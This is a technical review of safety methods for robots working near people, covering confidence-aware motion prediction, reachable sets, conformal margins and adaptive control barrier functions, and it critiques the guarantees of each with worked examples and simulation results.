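### How far to trust the 1% limit

Fisac and colleagues write that their paths will be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability", but their planner estimates a path's collision probability using the highest probability at any single moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic. This figure is only a lower limit on the chance of a collision over the whole path, so it can't provide the upper limit that a guarantee needs.

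The planner would accept a path covering 20 moments, each with a 0.9% chance of a collision. The total chance is 0.9% if the same few movements by the person would cause a collision at every moment, and 18% if a different movement would cause the collision at each one. People move continuously, so neighbouring moments overlap a great deal and the total is probably much nearer 0.9%, but the method doesn't establish how near. Adding up the 20 probabilities would give a true upper limit on the total, but the planner would then have to keep each moment to 0.05% on average, and might often find no path.

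The researchers reply that the robot keeps replanning, so it never has to carry out a plan that has begun to look dangerous. This holds if the robot can get out of the way in time. The simulated quadcopter moves at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction, while the person walks at about 1 m/s. If the quadcopter is directly in the person's path, it has to move 0.15 m sideways, which takes at least 0.6 s, and the person walks 0.6 m in that time. If the person does something unexpected when closer than that, the quadcopter can't get clear in time. The estimate of β can fall only after the person has done something unexpected, so it gives no protection against the first unexpected step.

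Even at low confidence, the model can also underestimate how far a person will walk in an unexpected direction. At β = 0 it predicts random wandering, which covers much less ground than walking purposefully one way. At β = 0.1 in the worked example, the chance of five sidesteps in a row is 0.332⁵, or 0.4%. That is below the 1% limit, so the planner could treat a spot five steps to the side as free in five steps' time, even though a person heading for a door that the robot doesn't know about would be standing there. This may partly explain why the low-confidence robot came closer to people who were avoiding the spill.

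Changing β also cannot add an action that the model lacks. The quadcopter's model lets the person stand still or walk at the estimated speed, which is a running average of recent measurements. If the person breaks into a run, the predicted movements are too short at every value of β until the average catches up. This is the same mistake as at the assembly station. The model also gives standing still the same value as walking straight to the goal, since neither adds any distance, so the robot's confidence does not fall when a person stops to look at a phone.

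The method assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues regard this as cautious, because a person who reacts will usually try to avoid a collision. But two people in a corridor often step aside in the same direction, and a quadcopter that ignores reactions can make the same mistake. In the later journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a person can always make a move that the model assigned too little probability. *CoCoNav* (2026) instead sets a robot's margins from the size of its recent prediction errors, which requires no model of what the person wants.

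### Turning confidence into a range of actions

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to self-driving cars and replaced the random wanderer with a reachable set. Their human model is Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts what another driver will do from the road layout and the recent movements of nearby cars. For each control, such as acceleration, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The car widens this prediction as its confidence falls:

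a ~ N(μ, σ²/β)

Here a is the driver's action and N is a normal distribution, or bell curve. At β = 1 the car uses the network's prediction unchanged, and at the lowest setting, β = 0.03, the standard deviation is almost six times as large. The car updates its confidence using Bayes' rule with smoothing, as the quadcopter does.

It then cuts off the tails of the curve to get a range of actions, and computes everywhere the other car could go in the next three seconds if its driver stayed within that range. This area includes where the car would go if the driver held the most extreme action throughout, so it covers a driver who keeps acting unexpectedly, provided each action is within the range.

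The range is narrow, however, because Nakamura and Bansal keep only the central 7.5% of the distribution. If σ is 1 m/s², that means ±0.09 m/s² around the predicted acceleration at full confidence and ±0.54 m/s² at the lowest. Over three seconds, these differences shift the other car's position by up to 0.4 m and 2.4 m respectively. Even at the lowest confidence, the range covers only about 41% of the originally predicted distribution at any one moment. They chose 7.5% because it gave sets about as large as those that Trajectron++ produces by random sampling. Real drivers rarely hold an extreme action for three seconds, so the sets are less optimistic than 7.5% suggests, but they are still far from the worst case.

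The main technical achievement is updating the reachable set quickly. Computing a reachable set is slow, and this one changes whenever the confidence does. The researchers treated the limits of the action range as extra inputs and computed the sets for all the ranges in advance. This gives the problem 14 dimensions, but the usual grid-based methods can handle only about six, so they trained a neural network to approximate the answer. With the network, checking for a possible collision on the road takes 3.7 milliseconds on average.

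The network is fast, but in some situations it can place the edge of the set too close to the other car, and Nakamura and Bansal give no limit on this error. They also assume that the limits of the action range change linearly over the three seconds, and the network is valid only for the ranges on which they trained it. The worst-case sets that protect a worker from a robot arm are much cruder, but a simple formula can compute them, so they avoid the network's error.

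The researchers tested the method on two rare events from recorded traffic. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the outside lane as the self-driving car approaches at 21 m/s. With confidence updates, the car detects the danger 52 m before the stop line and brakes gently to a halt. Without them, it detects the danger only 10 m before the line and crashes, because it needs 22 m to stop even when braking as hard as it can. In the other, a driver ignores a stop sign. The car with updates detects this 48 m before the line and stops, while the car without them detects it only 6 m before the line and crashes.

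These examples show how a confidence estimate can give two seconds of warning, but not how often it would, because the researchers chose two scenes in which they expected the predictor to fail and tuned the lowest β by hand on those scenes. The researchers also don't report how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

### Faster predictions around several people

The quadcopter's original software checked every grid position the person might reach, which limited how fast it could predict and for how many people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep the β model but follow 8,192 randomly sampled walkers at once on a graphics processor. Each prediction for one person takes about 8 milliseconds. They report a 300-fold speed-up, but this is relative to unoptimised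 code on an ordinary processor. Compiled code on the same processor took 0.23 seconds, so the graphics processor accounts for a factor of about 29.

That still matters a good deal, because if a person walks at 1.42 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.24 m in a tenth of a second. In a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, a real wheeled robot drove among up to five people at an average of 0.7 m/s. With a faster planner and two people to predict, it reached 1.1 m/s.

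The extra speed didn't bring a stronger safety guarantee. The planner adds a large penalty to any path point with a collision probability of 10% or more. That threshold is ten times the quadcopter's, and the planner can in principle exceed it because the limit is only a penalty. There is no bound on tracking error. When the path planner found no collision-free route in time, the robot kept following its previous path. With a verified stop, it would have braked.

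The predictions for several people also covered most of the free floor, which made the robot too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore removed fast movements from the prediction for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This made the robot more useful, but its predictions no longer account for a stationary person setting off briskly, as people often do.

The researchers observed near-misses but don't say how many. They attribute the near-misses to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour, and suggest adding a method such as FaSTrack. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, which the prediction method does not account for. Their trial is still better evidence about a shared room than the replayed walks, because the people in it could see the robot and get in its way.

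### Acting in order to learn about a person

The quadcopter only watches the person, but a robot can learn faster by acting and observing the response, as the table-carrying robot did. Control engineers call this dual control, because the same action must both advance the task and gather information. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a planner that does this. In the driving simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that probed another driver's aims did better than one that learned passively, although the experiment assumed that how the driver made decisions never changed.

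Probing can bring a robot closer to people. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, measured this in simulation by counting how often a safety filter had to correct the robot. One robot sought out situations where it was unsure what the person would do, one avoided such situations, and one simply headed for its goal. The simulated person tended to move towards a goal and away from the robot. The table gives the average number of corrections in 100 time steps.

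| What the robot has to learn | Seeks uncertainty | Heads for its goal | Avoids uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves regardless of the robot | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Both, using a neural network | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

When the robot had to learn how the person reacted to it, exploring produced the best model but required about three times as many corrections as heading for the goal. The avoiding robot predicted the person's movements accurately while it stayed away, but its model was poor in other situations. Exploration made no difference when the person's movements didn't depend on the robot, because watching the person was enough.

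These counts measure corrections, not collisions, so they don't show that exploration hurts people. But the safety filter depends on the same human model that the robot is trying to improve. The filter is designed to satisfy its safety condition for 99.7% of the person's possible movements, which it does only if the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is right. If each correction independently had a 0.3% chance of failing, 19.7 corrections would carry about a 6% chance of at least one failure, compared with 2% for the robot that headed for its goal. The real chance could be higher early on, when the model is at its worst.

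The added risk depends on how close the robot must come to learn anything. When Pandya and Liu made the simulated person react from further away, the filter no longer reduced how well the exploring robot learned. A robot can therefore test whether someone will give way by visibly slowing down or changing direction several metres away, if people respond at that distance.

A more cautious way to explore is to check each experiment before carrying it out. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) does this for a quadcopter with unknown physical parameters. The software first finds a safe backup path, then generates pairs of paths, one conservative and one informative. It discards unsafe pairs and chooses the most valuable remaining pair within a cost budget. The verified stop for a learning arm follows the same logic. Near people, the backup would have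 to be safe whatever they did, and hovering in place may not be, because someone can walk into the quadcopter.

### Safety filters that count on learning

A robot that expects to learn more in the next second can be less cautious now. *Deception Game* (2023) introduced a safety filter that uses this fact by calculating what is safe from the robot's beliefs as well as everyone's positions. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, examines what happens when those beliefs are wrong.

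In Hu's simulation, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be either a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 m/s and the rider at up to 8 m/s. Once the probability of one type falls below 20%, the filter stops guarding against the movements that only that type could make. To make the test hard, the simulation controls the person with a policy trained to cause failures. Under this policy, the person moves ambiguously, which keeps the two probabilities close to even, so the car takes longer to tell the two types apart.

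With this filter, the car avoided collisions and stayed on the road in 94.3% of 1,000 trials, compared with 77.7% for a filter that did not account for learning and guarded against every movement. The second filter should in theory be safer, but both were neural networks that approximate the true safe set, and Hu points out that such filters carry no guarantee of their own.

Most of the remaining danger came from the car's wrong beliefs about the person. In a larger test of 20,000 runs, the car's inference failed in 475, meaning that the person did something the car had ruled out. Of these runs, 338 (71%) were unsafe, compared with 100 (0.5%) of the other 19,525. Hu therefore trained a separate classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference was likely to fail. In those situations, the car uses a more conservative filter instead of the belief-based one, or hands control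 back to a human driver. The classifier excluded about 5% of situations and raised the certified safety rate from 97.3% to 99.2%.

The classifier has much the same purpose as β, but it is meant to predict when the human model will fail, whereas β falls only after the model has failed. The classifier can do this because it was trained on a million simulated encounters with the same artificial opponent. The certified rate also applies to that opponent, and it assumes that the filter's corrections don't change how people behave. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible, but nobody has yet tested the method with real people.

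## Safety margins set from prediction errors around pedestrians

The quadcopter's estimate of collision risk depends on how accurately it models walking. Conformal prediction works without a model of why people move as they do. An engineer compares earlier predictions with where people went, then chooses a margin large enough to cover, for example, 90% of new errors. The systems described here keep the predictor fixed and adapt either the margin or the point at which a safety filter takes over.

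### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now, and an engineer has recorded the error of one such prediction in each of 99 walks. To cover a new error with a probability of at least 1 − α, the method sorts the recorded errors and uses the kth smallest as the margin, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and n is the number of recorded errors. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 m, the robot allows for the pedestrian being anywhere within 0.6 m of the predicted position.

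The proof only involves counting. If the new walk is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the margin. The argument holds even for a bad predictor, because larger errors produce a larger margin. With only eight recorded walks, k would be 9, and the method couldn't provide a finite margin.

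"Of the same kind" here means that the recorded and new walks are exchangeable, so every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable. An engineer could therefore pick one worker at random and record only that worker's walks. The margin would cover the same worker's next walk 90% of the time, but this guarantee would not extend to the person who takes over the shift. Successive moments within one walk usually aren't exchangeable either, because where someone is now depends on where they just were.

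Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that the 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. By their formula for a particular set, a margin based on 99 walks will usually cover between about 83% and 95% of new errors.

### Changing the margin after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference gives up exchangeability and corrects the margin as it goes along. In the version that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, the robot updates α after every prediction:

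α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α* − err(t))

Here α* is the miss rate the engineer will accept, err(t) is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. When α(t) is 0.10, the margin is the 90th percentile of past errors, and a smaller α(t) means a larger margin.

With α* = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, one miss changes α from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, so the margin moves up to the 94.5th percentile. Each success then adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so nine successes bring α back to 0.10. Three misses in a row, starting from 0.10, would lower α to −0.035. When α is below zero, the rule makes the margin infinite, so the robot has to treat the whole room as occupied.

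Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions, the share of misses differs from α* by no more than

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

If α starts at 0.1, this is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions. The proof requires no assumptions about how people behave or how often they change. It works because misses keep lowering α until the margin becomes infinite, and then another miss is impossible.

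But the bound only covers the average miss rate, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls a weaker guarantee than the usual one. For example, suppose someone stands still in a corridor for 180 predictions and the robot predicts their position exactly each time. The 180 successes raise α from 0.1 to 1, and the margin shrinks to the smallest error on record, which is zero. Then a second person walks in, and the robot mispredicts their position 20 times in a row. These misses lower α by 20 × 0.045 = 0.9, back to 0.1. The robot has missed exactly 10% of the 200 predictions, as guaranteed, but all of the misses involved the second person. At ten predictions a second, they lasted two seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.4 m/s to cover 2.8 m.

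An engineer could put a ceiling on α, so that a long run of easy predictions can't shrink the margin to nothing. A larger γ would also make the margin recover faster, but Gibbs and Candès warn that it makes the margin swing between too large and too small. They used γ = 0.005 to predict how much share prices would fluctuate. In windows of 500 trading days, their method covered close to 90% of outcomes, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed α failed badly. Coverage averaged over 500 days is a sensible aim for an investor, who can offset a bad week against good ones, but not for a robot near pedestrians, because safe encounters don't make up for a collision.

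### A margin for the barrier condition

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, wanted a guarantee for each time step instead. They set a margin on the control barrier condition, which limits how fast the gap between robot and person may shrink. In their simulations,

h = d² − 1

where d is the distance between the two in metres, so h is positive when they are more than 1 m apart. The robot must satisfy b ≥ 0, where b is dh/dt + h minus a small allowance for the time between commands. To calculate b, the robot would have to know what the person is about to do. It can only calculate a predicted value, b̂, from a forecast of the person's movement, and so it follows the stricter rule

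b̂ − λ ≥ 0

where λ is the margin. At a distance of 2 m, for example, h is 3. Ignoring the small allowance, the original condition lets the gap close at up to 0.75 m/s, and a margin of 1 reduces this to 0.5 m/s.

Conformal risk control chooses λ. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction from counting misses to limiting the average of a loss, provided that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Gonzales and colleagues define the loss as the amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin:

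L(λ) = max{0, |b − b̂| − λ}

λ is the smallest value for which the average loss in the calibration data, plus a correction for the limited amount of data, is at most α. If the recorded errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and α is 0.01, then λ is 0.45 without the correction. Only the last error exceeds this, by 0.05, so the average excess over all five is 0.01.

In this example, one error in five exceeds the margin, so an α of 0.01 doesn't mean a 1% failure rate. To bound the probability of failure, Gonzales and colleagues use Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity that averages α can exceed ε at most α/ε of the time. To keep the chance of failure to at most p, they add a further margin of ε = α/p. For α = 0.01 and p = 0.01, ε is 1, which lowers the permitted closing speed at 2 m by another 0.25 m/s.

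### Data that depend on one another

The errors from one encounter follow each other in time, so they are not exchangeable. Gonzales and colleagues therefore use a theorem from *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) that allows calibration points to have different weights. Point i of n gets the weight ρ^(n+1−i), where ρ is slightly below 1, so the latest points count most. The average loss is then at most α + D. The penalty D depends on how much the probabilities would change if each calibration point swapped places with the new one. It is zero for exchangeable data, and small if the points that differ most from the new one have little weight. With this penalty, the extra margin becomes ε = (α + D)/p.

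D is usually unknown, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge. Gonzales and colleagues expect it to be small because human movement changes gradually. That is plausible during one person's walk, but the prediction errors can change abruptly when the robot encounters someone new.

The weights may not suit this use either. To set the margin at a given step, the software pools all the errors from that step to the end of each recorded encounter. According to the paper, the weights emphasise the more recent steps, so in an 80-step encounter the margin for step 10 would depend mostly on the final steps, when the robot and the person have often already passed each other. Farinhas and colleagues recommend weighting recent data more heavily because they usually resemble the next point, but that reason doesn't apply here.

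Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. With ρ = 0.99, a value Farinhas and colleagues used in their experiments, the weights add up to less than 99 however many encounters the engineer records, so the correction for limited data never falls below a hundredth of the largest possible loss. With α = 0.01, the rule therefore has a solution only if the largest possible loss is below 1. Gonzales and colleagues assume that a largest loss exists but give no value for it or for ρ. They write that users don't need to know the bound in practice, but the formula for λ contains it.

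### How the network sets the margin, and the simulations

A single λ large enough for the worst part of an encounter makes the robot too cautious during the rest of it. Gonzales and colleagues therefore calculated margins for many simulated situations and trained a small neural network to reproduce them. Its inputs are the robot's state, the person's predicted state, the distance between them, the predicted barrier value and the time step. In use, the network supplies a new λ every tenth of a second.

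In the one-person test, a simulated robot and person met head-on, and the person passed on the left or right at random. Each method had 100 runs of 8 seconds. In the crowd test, a program trained on recordings of real pedestrians generated the people's movements. Each method had 100 runs for each of five combinations of start and goal, or 500 in total. The sampling planner in the table tries many paths and has no formal guarantee.

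| Test and method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person: barrier filter without a margin | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| One person: fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| One person: margin set by the network | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd: barrier filter without a margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd: fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd: margin set by the network | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
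| Crowd: sampling planner | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

The network's margin clearly reduced collisions in the crowd, from 194 in 500 runs to 15, and the robot still reached its goal in 85% of runs. The comparison with the fixed margin is less clear in the one-person test, because the difference between two collisions in 100 runs and none could easily be luck. In that test, the network mainly made the robot more useful, since the robot rarely made much progress in 8 seconds with the fixed margin.

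All the people were simulated, and 15 collisions in 500 runs would still be far too many for a robot in a real corridor. This collision rate would matter less if a verified stop took over before contact, as in the learning arm discussed earlier. The paper describes no such fallback, even for moments when no command satisfies the stricter condition.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that if the robot satisfies the condition with the calibrated margin plus ε, h will be at least zero at the next step with a probability of at least 1 − p. This guarantee doesn't cover the network's output, which only approximates the calibrated margins, and nothing in the proof limits how far below them it can fall. Training also penalises a margin that is too small no more heavily than one that is too large by the same amount, although only a margin that is too small endangers anyone. Gonzales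 and colleagues write that the robot did not quite achieve the intended 99%, attribute the shortfall to the network's errors and conclude that they can't fully guarantee safety in practice.

Another gap is that the theorem needs the extra margin ε, but the algorithm that runs on the robot uses only the network's λ. The paper's description of its settings is also confusing. It relates α = 0.01 to a value of 0.99 for the quantity this report calls p, but a 99% guarantee needs p = 0.01. Taken literally, p = 0.99 gives an ε of about 0.01 and a guarantee that each step is safe with a probability of at least 1%.

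The network can't fully explain the shortfall, because the robot still collided in 10.2% of the crowd runs with the fixed margin, which uses no network. A robot that hardly moves may get in the way of people who expect it to keep going. No margin on the robot's own commands can prevent collisions caused by people walking into it.

The barrier in the one-person test depends only on positions, but the robot's commands set its steering and acceleration, which change its velocity before its position. dh/dt at a given moment is therefore the same whatever the command, so the condition as printed doesn't distinguish between commands. The software presumably uses an extended version that looks further ahead, and the proof would have to cover that version.

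### Per step, per journey and on average

Even if it holds exactly, a guarantee that each step is safe with a probability of 99% does not ensure the same probability for a whole journey. If failures are independent, the chance that a journey of 100 steps contains no failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Failures at neighbouring steps usually occur together, as on the quadcopter's path, and if they all fell in the same few journeys, 99% of journeys could be free of them. The only upper bound on the chance of a failure that holds however the failures are related is the sum of the 100 per-step chances of 1%, which is 100% and therefore guarantees nothing.

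| What a 99% guarantee applies to | What it implies for a journey of 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Each step | About 37% of journeys without a failure if failures are independent, and anything from 0% to 99% if they are not |
| Each journey | At least 99% of journeys without a failure |
| The long-run average | No limit for any one journey |

Over 100 journeys of 100 steps each, an average failure rate of 1% means 100 failures in 10,000 steps. These could all happen in one journey, or there could be one in every journey.

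The one-person runs had 80 steps, so independent failures at 1% per step would put at least one violation in 55% of runs. If the violation rates in the table count runs, as the collision rates do, the 15% measured for the network's margin is compatible with 99% safety at each step. But 99% per step is a weak standard, so meeting it is little evidence that the robot did well.

To get a 99% guarantee for a 100-step journey, a per-step method could require 99.99% at each step, since the chances of failure then add up to at most 1%. In the method of Gonzales and colleagues, this would raise ε from 1 to 100 if α stayed at 0.01. At 2 m, the robot would then have to back away at more than 20 m/s. Reducing α to 0.0001 would keep ε at 1 but require about 100 times as much calibration data.

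It is easier to calibrate on whole journeys from the start. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) record only the largest prediction error in each journey. Each journey then gives one number, so the margin covers the entire journey with the chosen probability, however the errors within it depend on each other.

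### When the margin changes how people walk

Gonzales and colleagues calibrated their margins with a nominal robot, whose barrier filter had no margin, and then deployed a robot that kept further away. Pedestrians may respond differently to the two robots. In their crowd example, the robot with the margin slowed down and waited where the nominal robot cut across. Someone walking towards a waiting robot might carry on, hesitate or go round it, and the calibration data contain few such encounters. The prediction errors could become larger or smaller, so the calibrated margin no longer covers them with a known probability.

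The errors can change even if people ignore the robot. Because h uses the squared distance, an error of 0.5 m/s in a person's predicted approach speed causes an error in dh/dt of 1 at 1 m, but 3 at 3 m. A robot that stays further from people than in the calibration data will therefore have larger barrier errors, though it will also have more room to spare.

Binny and Dixit call the general problem endogenous distribution shift, because the robot's own change of behaviour causes it. They propose deploying the new robot, recording how people respond, recalculating the margin and repeating until the margin stops changing. They prove that this process converges if people respond weakly enough to changes in the margin. In simulations with two or three agents, it raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. However, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for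 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that convergence does not guarantee safety in earlier rounds.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance to protect those early rounds. If q is the margin that the latest data support, r is the current margin and q is the smaller of the two, the next margin is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how strongly other agents' movements respond when the margin changes. In a simulation with six quadcopters, r began at 8 m, the first data supported 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update it had fallen to about 1 m.

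Another simulation had a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that deliberately did not account for this reaction. The target was to cover 90% of journeys. A margin of about 0.54 m, calibrated on people who didn't react, covered almost no journeys. Recalibrating after each round without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero at first, but it later recovered. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target and the margin settled at about 0.78 m.

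A pedestrian who leaves the predicted area by moving away from the car is in no danger, so a loss of coverage does not necessarily mean a collision. In the quadcopter test, every method avoided collisions. Still, the pedestrian example shows that nominal 90% coverage can fall to nearly 0% when people respond to the vehicle. The main weakness of the remedy is κ, the limit on how strongly people respond. The pedestrian's reactions were specified in the simulation, but an engineer would have to estimate κ for real people, and a single person who responds more strongly than the estimate would break the guarantee.

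Another option is to keep the deployed robot's behaviour close to the behaviour that produced the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) tunes a setting of the policy itself, using data gathered under a policy already known to be safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) collects its calibration data with the safety filter already switching between policies, and uses only one moment from each run. A similar step for the network of Gonzales and colleagues would be to run it with new simulated people and calibrate an additional margin on the results. This margin would cover the network's errors, but it would also change the robot's behaviour again.

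### Changing when a learned filter takes over

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the α rule to decide when a robot should switch from its task policy, which pursues the goal, to a learned safe policy, which avoids obstacles. A neural network gives each situation a safety value, which is positive if the network predicts that the safe policy will avoid a failure. Another estimate, Q, predicts the safety value that will follow from an action. A conventional filter switches to the safe policy whenever Q for the task policy's action falls below a fixed threshold. But Q is least reliable in situations that were rare in training, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for this.

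Adaptive Conformal Filtering checks Q after every step. The next camera image gives the robot a fresh estimate of how safe the last action was, and the software records how far Q was too high. It then takes a percentile of these overestimates, q, and updates the percentile with the rule of Gibbs and Candès. The task policy may act only if

Q − q ≥ 0.98ε + 0.02l

where ε is the required safety value and l is the current distance to the nearest obstacle. After several misses q becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over. After a long run of good predictions q falls to zero.

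Under the theorem, the next safety value falls below its predicted lower limit in at most a share α* of steps in the long run. The theorem does not assume exchangeability and, unlike that of Gonzales and colleagues, applies to the filter as it actually runs. Huriot and colleagues call it a "soft safety guarantee", a fair description because the main α* in their experiments was 0.2, allowing such misses in up to one step in five.

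They also claim that at least 1 − α* of the task policy's own steps will be safe, which doesn't follow from the theorem. In one of their tests with α* = 0.2, the safe policy was in control for 424 of 1,000 steps. The theorem allows 200 misses, and if all 200 fell in the 576 steps the task policy controlled, about 35% of its steps would be misses.

A more serious problem is that the learned safety value is checked against its own later estimate. If the camera system overlooks a person, Q will be high before the step and the new estimate will be high after it, so the software records no error, α rises and the margin shrinks. The X-15's gain changer had a similar flaw. The method also shows only that handing over to the safe policy looks like the better choice, not that the policy is safe.

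The tests used simulated cars and obstacles, with no people. In the simpler test, a car steered towards a goal past two obstacles, in 16 runs per method. With the dynamics used in training, the car averaged 1.2 of about 600 steps per run below the required safety value with the fixed threshold, and none with the adaptive one. When the researchers randomly disturbed speed and steering, the averages were 3.4 steps with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. Every car reached its goal all five times.

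In the harder test, the car had only camera images to work from, and some obstacles were ones it could push. Each method had 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Method | Unsafe steps per run | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α* = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α* = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
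| Adaptive, α* = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With α* = 0.2, the adaptive filter had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed one, although the safe policy was in control for about as long. This suggests that it switched at better moments rather than just being more cautious. In the simpler test, the adaptive filter switched more often, so a higher fixed threshold might have done as well there. "Unsafe" in both tests refers to the learned safety value, not actual collisions. Both filters cut the number of goals reached by about four fifths.

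Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adapted threshold over from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. This would suit a robot whose errors have a lasting cause, such as an unfamiliar floor. But around pedestrians, the early misses would happen near real people, so an engineer should collect them with the robot moving slowly or with nobody in the room, although the second option would leave the filter calibrated for an empty room.

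## Robots that re-estimate friction, load and other changed dynamics

A robot also has to predict its own motion, which depends on things that can change during a shift, such as the grip of the floor or the weight of a load. On a level floor, a wheeled robot that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the tyres grip. Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s and its engineers know only that μ lies between 0.2, for a wet floor, and 0.8, for a clean, dry one. The robot must then allow 1.02 m. If measurements narrow the range to 0.5–0.8, it can allow 0.41 m and work much closer to shelves and people.

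This bound fails on a wet patch with μ = 0.2 because the measurements, though correct, came from a different part of the floor. If the robot starts braking on the wet patch 0.41 m from someone standing still, it hits them at 1.55 m/s.

### A margin that shrinks with the uncertainty

The robot can narrow the range by set-membership identification, which keeps every value of the friction coefficient μ that fits the measurements. When the tyres are at the limit of their grip, the robot decelerates at μg. Suppose it measures 6.4 m/s², with an error of at most 1.5 m/s². Then μ must be between 0.50 and 0.81, which includes the whole original range of 0.5 to 0.8, so this measurement removes no values. Later measurements can remove values but never restore them, because the method assumes that the true value stays the same.

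Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, combined this method with a control barrier function, the safety margin h whose rate of decrease the controller limits. A simple case is a robot that drifts down a slope towards a wall at an unknown speed θ. If h is its distance from the wall and u is the speed at which its motors drive it away,

dh/dt = u − θ

The controller has only an estimate of θ, written θ̂, so it requires

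u − θ̂ ≥ −γ(h − E²/(2Γ))

Here E is the largest possible error in the estimate, Γ sets how fast the estimate adapts, and γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. E²/(2Γ) is a reserve distance that allows for the uncertainty. If θ could be anything from 0 to 0.4 m/s and Γ is 0.4 m/s², the reserve is 0.20 m. Once measurements narrow that range to a width of 0.1 m/s, the reserve is just over 1 cm. A larger Γ would also shrink the reserve, but Lopez and colleagues warn that very fast adaptation has undesirable effects.

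In this example, the estimate follows the rule dθ̂/dt = Γ, so it rises steadily towards faster drift, and the designer can cap it at the top of the known range. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and the controller uses a separate one to carry out its task.

The rule makes a short proof possible. The controller can't calculate how h will change, because θ is unknown, but it can calculate how h − (θ̂ − θ)²/(2Γ) will change. Here h changes at a rate of u − θ and the subtracted term at θ̂ − θ, so the difference changes at u − θ̂, which doesn't contain θ. The controller can therefore keep the difference from falling below zero, and since h is never smaller than the difference, h stays at or above zero too.

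*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) introduced adaptive barrier functions, which were much stricter because they never allowed the margin to fall. A robot that started 2 m from the wall could never move closer. A modified version applied the rule only near the wall, but there it could make the motors switch on and off rapidly.

Lopez and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that had to pull up into a half loop without exceeding a pitch rate of 50 degrees per second. Two of its aerodynamic constants were unknown. Measurements narrowed the ranges of their possible values by 63% and 90.5%, and the aircraft reached 97.9% of the permitted rate. In a gentler manoeuvre, the range for the first constant narrowed by only 16.5%, because the motion revealed little about it. Friction is hard to estimate for the same reason. Braking gently at 1 m/s²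 shows only that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.1, and the robot has to brake harder to learn more.

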